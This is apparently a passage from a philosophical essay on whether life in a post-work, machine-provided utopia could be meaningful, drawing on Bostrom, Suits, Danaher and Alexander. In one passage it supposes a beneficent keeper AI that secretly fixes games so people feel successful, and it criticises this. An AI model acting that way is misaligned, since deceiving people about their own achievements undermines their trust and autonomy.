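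Artificial purposes give people a reason to be active. A golfer wants to get a ball into eighteen holes using only a club, though carrying it round and dropping it in would be easier. People who could have anything done for them could likewise adopt goals they can achieve only by their own efforts.

For people who find such goals fake, Bostrom suggests purposes that come from other people. If Ann cares about Ben, and Ben wants Ann herself to do something, she can't satisfy him by sending a machine. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* finds this a little gimmicky, and describes a version in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. Bostrom and his interviewer also discuss more ordinary cases. A wedding guest who has an AI write his speech may disappoint the couple even if the speech is excellent, and a robot can't keep up a family's traditions for them. The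 Independent gives another of Bostrom's examples, a handmade gift for someone you care about.

I think this is Bostrom's best reply, because it shows that superb machines don't make people redundant in every way. If Ruth's sister wants Ruth to visit her in hospital, a charming humanoid that remembers jokes better than Ruth does is no substitute. The weakness is that people may come to want each other less. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, had a friend who still preferred talking to him about her problems to talking to an AI, but she didn't feel that way about all her friends. Bostrom accepts that artificial companions could remove one of the ways people are useful to each other.

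He also hopes people would notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He suggests that urgent problems now hide these values from us, as the sun hides the stars during the day.

Someone who lived for thousands of years might still run out of interesting things to do. Bostrom thinks technology could abolish the feeling of boredom, but that a life can be boring even if nobody finds it so. He mentions a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who, much like Taylor's happy Sisyphus, enjoys repetitive work. The character has rewired his mind to delight in carving furniture legs and has made hundreds of thousands of them. But Bostrom doubts that everything has to be new to be worth having. If novelty mattered most, he jokes, nothing in adult life could compete with the toy xylophone you got when you turned one. You might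 run out of new things to find in Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but a cup of tea on your 200th birthday could be as good as the one you drank a century before.

### What the book leaves open

None of this changes the world for the better, which some philosophers think a meaningful life requires. Hammerton describes Bostrom's response to Thaddeus Metz, who holds that for their lives to have meaning, people must be oriented toward the good in a way that produces value. People whose effort is redundant can't produce any. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, probably better than we can, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. He also develops his own theory of meaning, on which that could be enough.

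Hammerton enjoyed the book and thinks it shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, but he complains that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend that theory against its rivals. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning, but in Hammerton's view he doesn't explain how to weigh these goods against each other. Hammerton also thinks the book lacks a proper conclusion. Reviewers whom the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* similarly complain that Bostrom surveys the possible answers and then runs out of time.

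The missing weights matter for anyone who relies on the dystopian intuition, because a life with less meaning, like a life with less control, could still be good overall.

### Whether games could fill a life

Several of Bostrom's replies rely on people setting themselves tasks they could avoid, and the philosopher Bernard Suits thought this was all anyone would do in a perfect world. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. He imagined a utopia in which machines supply every material need and all knowledge is already available. A man there who builds a house because he loves carpentry is playing a game, since he could have had one by asking, and so is a scientist who works out a result she could have looked up. Suits concluded that playing games is the ideal of existence, because it is what people would do if they didn't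 have to do anything.

Suits moves rather quickly from what would be left to do to what would be best to do. People can also enjoy their friends or listen to music without trying to overcome anything. But Suits has a good answer to those who think a life without necessary tasks must be passive, because his utopians could work as hard as anyone does now.

John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of technology, builds on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks we should welcome the end of paid work because much of it is bad for the people who do it. He also expects machines to take over more and more of the discovery and problem-solving that now give people a sense of achievement. He therefore suggests that people turn to games in a broad sense, meaning activities with fairly trivial stakes in which they can still master skills, do difficult things and make friends. The value of these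 activities lies in how people play, even if the result is worthless.

Chess is an encouraging example. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone, but millions of people still play and follow matches between humans. Being worse than a machine at something evidently doesn't make it feel pointless. But other things still depend on chess players, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that games could fill a whole life.

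### Stakes that a keeper can cancel

People often complain that such games would be hollow because a keeper could cancel any loss. Bostrom answers, in Alexander's summary, that a climber on Everest could already hire a helicopter to the top. Everyone knows that this would be cheating, so having the option doesn't spoil the climb.

Rescue by a keeper is different, because the climber can't choose to do without it. If the humanoids will catch her whenever she slips, her climb is more like one on an indoor wall. Alexander therefore likes Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where nobody comes to the rescue. These would restore the danger, but he points out that a climber dying in a crevasse might scream that she has changed her mind. A beneficent AI would then have to let her die or break its promise not to rescue her. If it broke that promise once, no later climber could believe she was at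 risk.

Most games don't need stakes like these. The prospect of losing is enough to make a chess player try. A keeper could still ruin chess by fixing the result, as a father does when he lets his daughter win. If she finds out, she will probably value her earlier wins less. A keeper that wanted everyone to feel successful would have a motive to do the same, and it would be much harder to catch than her father. The complaint is therefore strong against a keeper that secretly interferes in games or won't let people lose, but weak against one that stays out of them.

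Alexander also has doubts about what complete knowledge would do to sport. Suppose a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in two years from her genes and training plan. The winner would be whoever had the right genes and never missed a session. This would make weightlifting dull to watch, but I doubt that it would spoil the sport for most lifters, since nearly everyone who enters a marathon knows that someone else will win.

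Defenders of utopia can also reply that much of present life is already like life in utopia. Alexander says that most of us aren't transforming society, just getting by. He imagines a British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog and plays snooker, and whom nobody accuses of living in a fantasy. People in rich countries grow vegetables that cost more than the ones in the shop, and they are unlikely to starve if they start a business and it fails.

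The reply works well for hobbies and some careers, but less well for jobs that somebody has to do. If a nurse hadn't taken her post, the hospital would have hired another, so in one sense it didn't need her in particular, but it did need a nurse. In a post-instrumental world it wouldn't need a human at all. The reply is weaker still for parents, who at present are very hard to replace. So a gardener with a private income would probably lose almost nothing from the change, while the mother of a sick child would probably lose something that most people consider central to their lives, though she might still accept gladly if the machine could cure the child.

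### Value or habit

For most of history, anyone who did nothing useful was a burden, and other people told them so. People who had learned to feel bad when idle probably ate better. This would explain why an unneeded life seems empty to us even if it isn't. The LessWrong reviewer takes roughly this view, arguing that Bostrom works too hard to satisfy values that are mostly adaptations to recent conditions, and asks why he says so little about Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that our goals depend on where we are now, so a very different life can seem like somebody else's.

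The people who already live without being needed don't show whether such a life is empty. Many retired people are content, but they can feel that they have earned their rest, and their families often rely on them. Rich heirs have never had to work, and if some of them feel useless, that may be because everyone around them admires people with jobs. Most lottery winners keep working, as we would expect whether a life without work is empty in itself or only feels empty because others admire people with jobs.

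Waiting to see whether the emptiness fades would not be decisive either. A habit formed under scarcity should weaken once the scarcity has gone, perhaps over a generation or two. But people also get used to real losses, so the residents' contentment might be another adaptive preference. We would learn more if the feeling persisted among people who had grown up with no need to work and had never heard work praised. Even then, the wish to be useful might be innate and still mislead people when there is plenty, as a taste for sugar does.

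A more promising approach is to compare which unnecessary activities seem empty. People find rolling a stone emptier than chess, friendship or playing the cello, which suggests that they respond to something other than whether anyone needs the result. If the feeling were only a habit of disapproving of idleness, all of these should seem about equally empty.

An experiment by Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec, published in 2008, points the same way. They paid people to assemble Lego figures, offering slightly less for each new one, and let them stop whenever they liked. For one group, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other, the experimenter took each figure apart while the person was building the next. People in the first group built about 11 figures on average, and those in the second about 7. Nobody needed the figures in either case, so the second group was apparently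 discouraged by seeing their work undone. A dislike of wasted effort could be a habit from hard times too. Even then, it would count against Sisyphus's life but not Underhill's, as long as the humanoids leave his screen door the way he mended it.

A fairer test would use work that people care about. Researchers could have volunteers read to hospice patients for six months, and tell half of them at the start that a machine the patients liked just as much would otherwise have done the reading. If those volunteers found the work as meaningful as the others did, it would suggest that people don't have to be needed as long as somebody is glad they came. If they found it less meaningful, we still wouldn't know whether they had noticed a real loss or were just unused to the situation. Researchers would have to repeat the study with people who had grown up with such machines to find out.

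Suits didn't expect his utopians to be satisfied. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, some of them decide that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are only playing games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by machines, and that people need to solve the old scientific problems again. They win over their neighbours and outlaw the machines. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for human survival, which is true now that the machines are gone.
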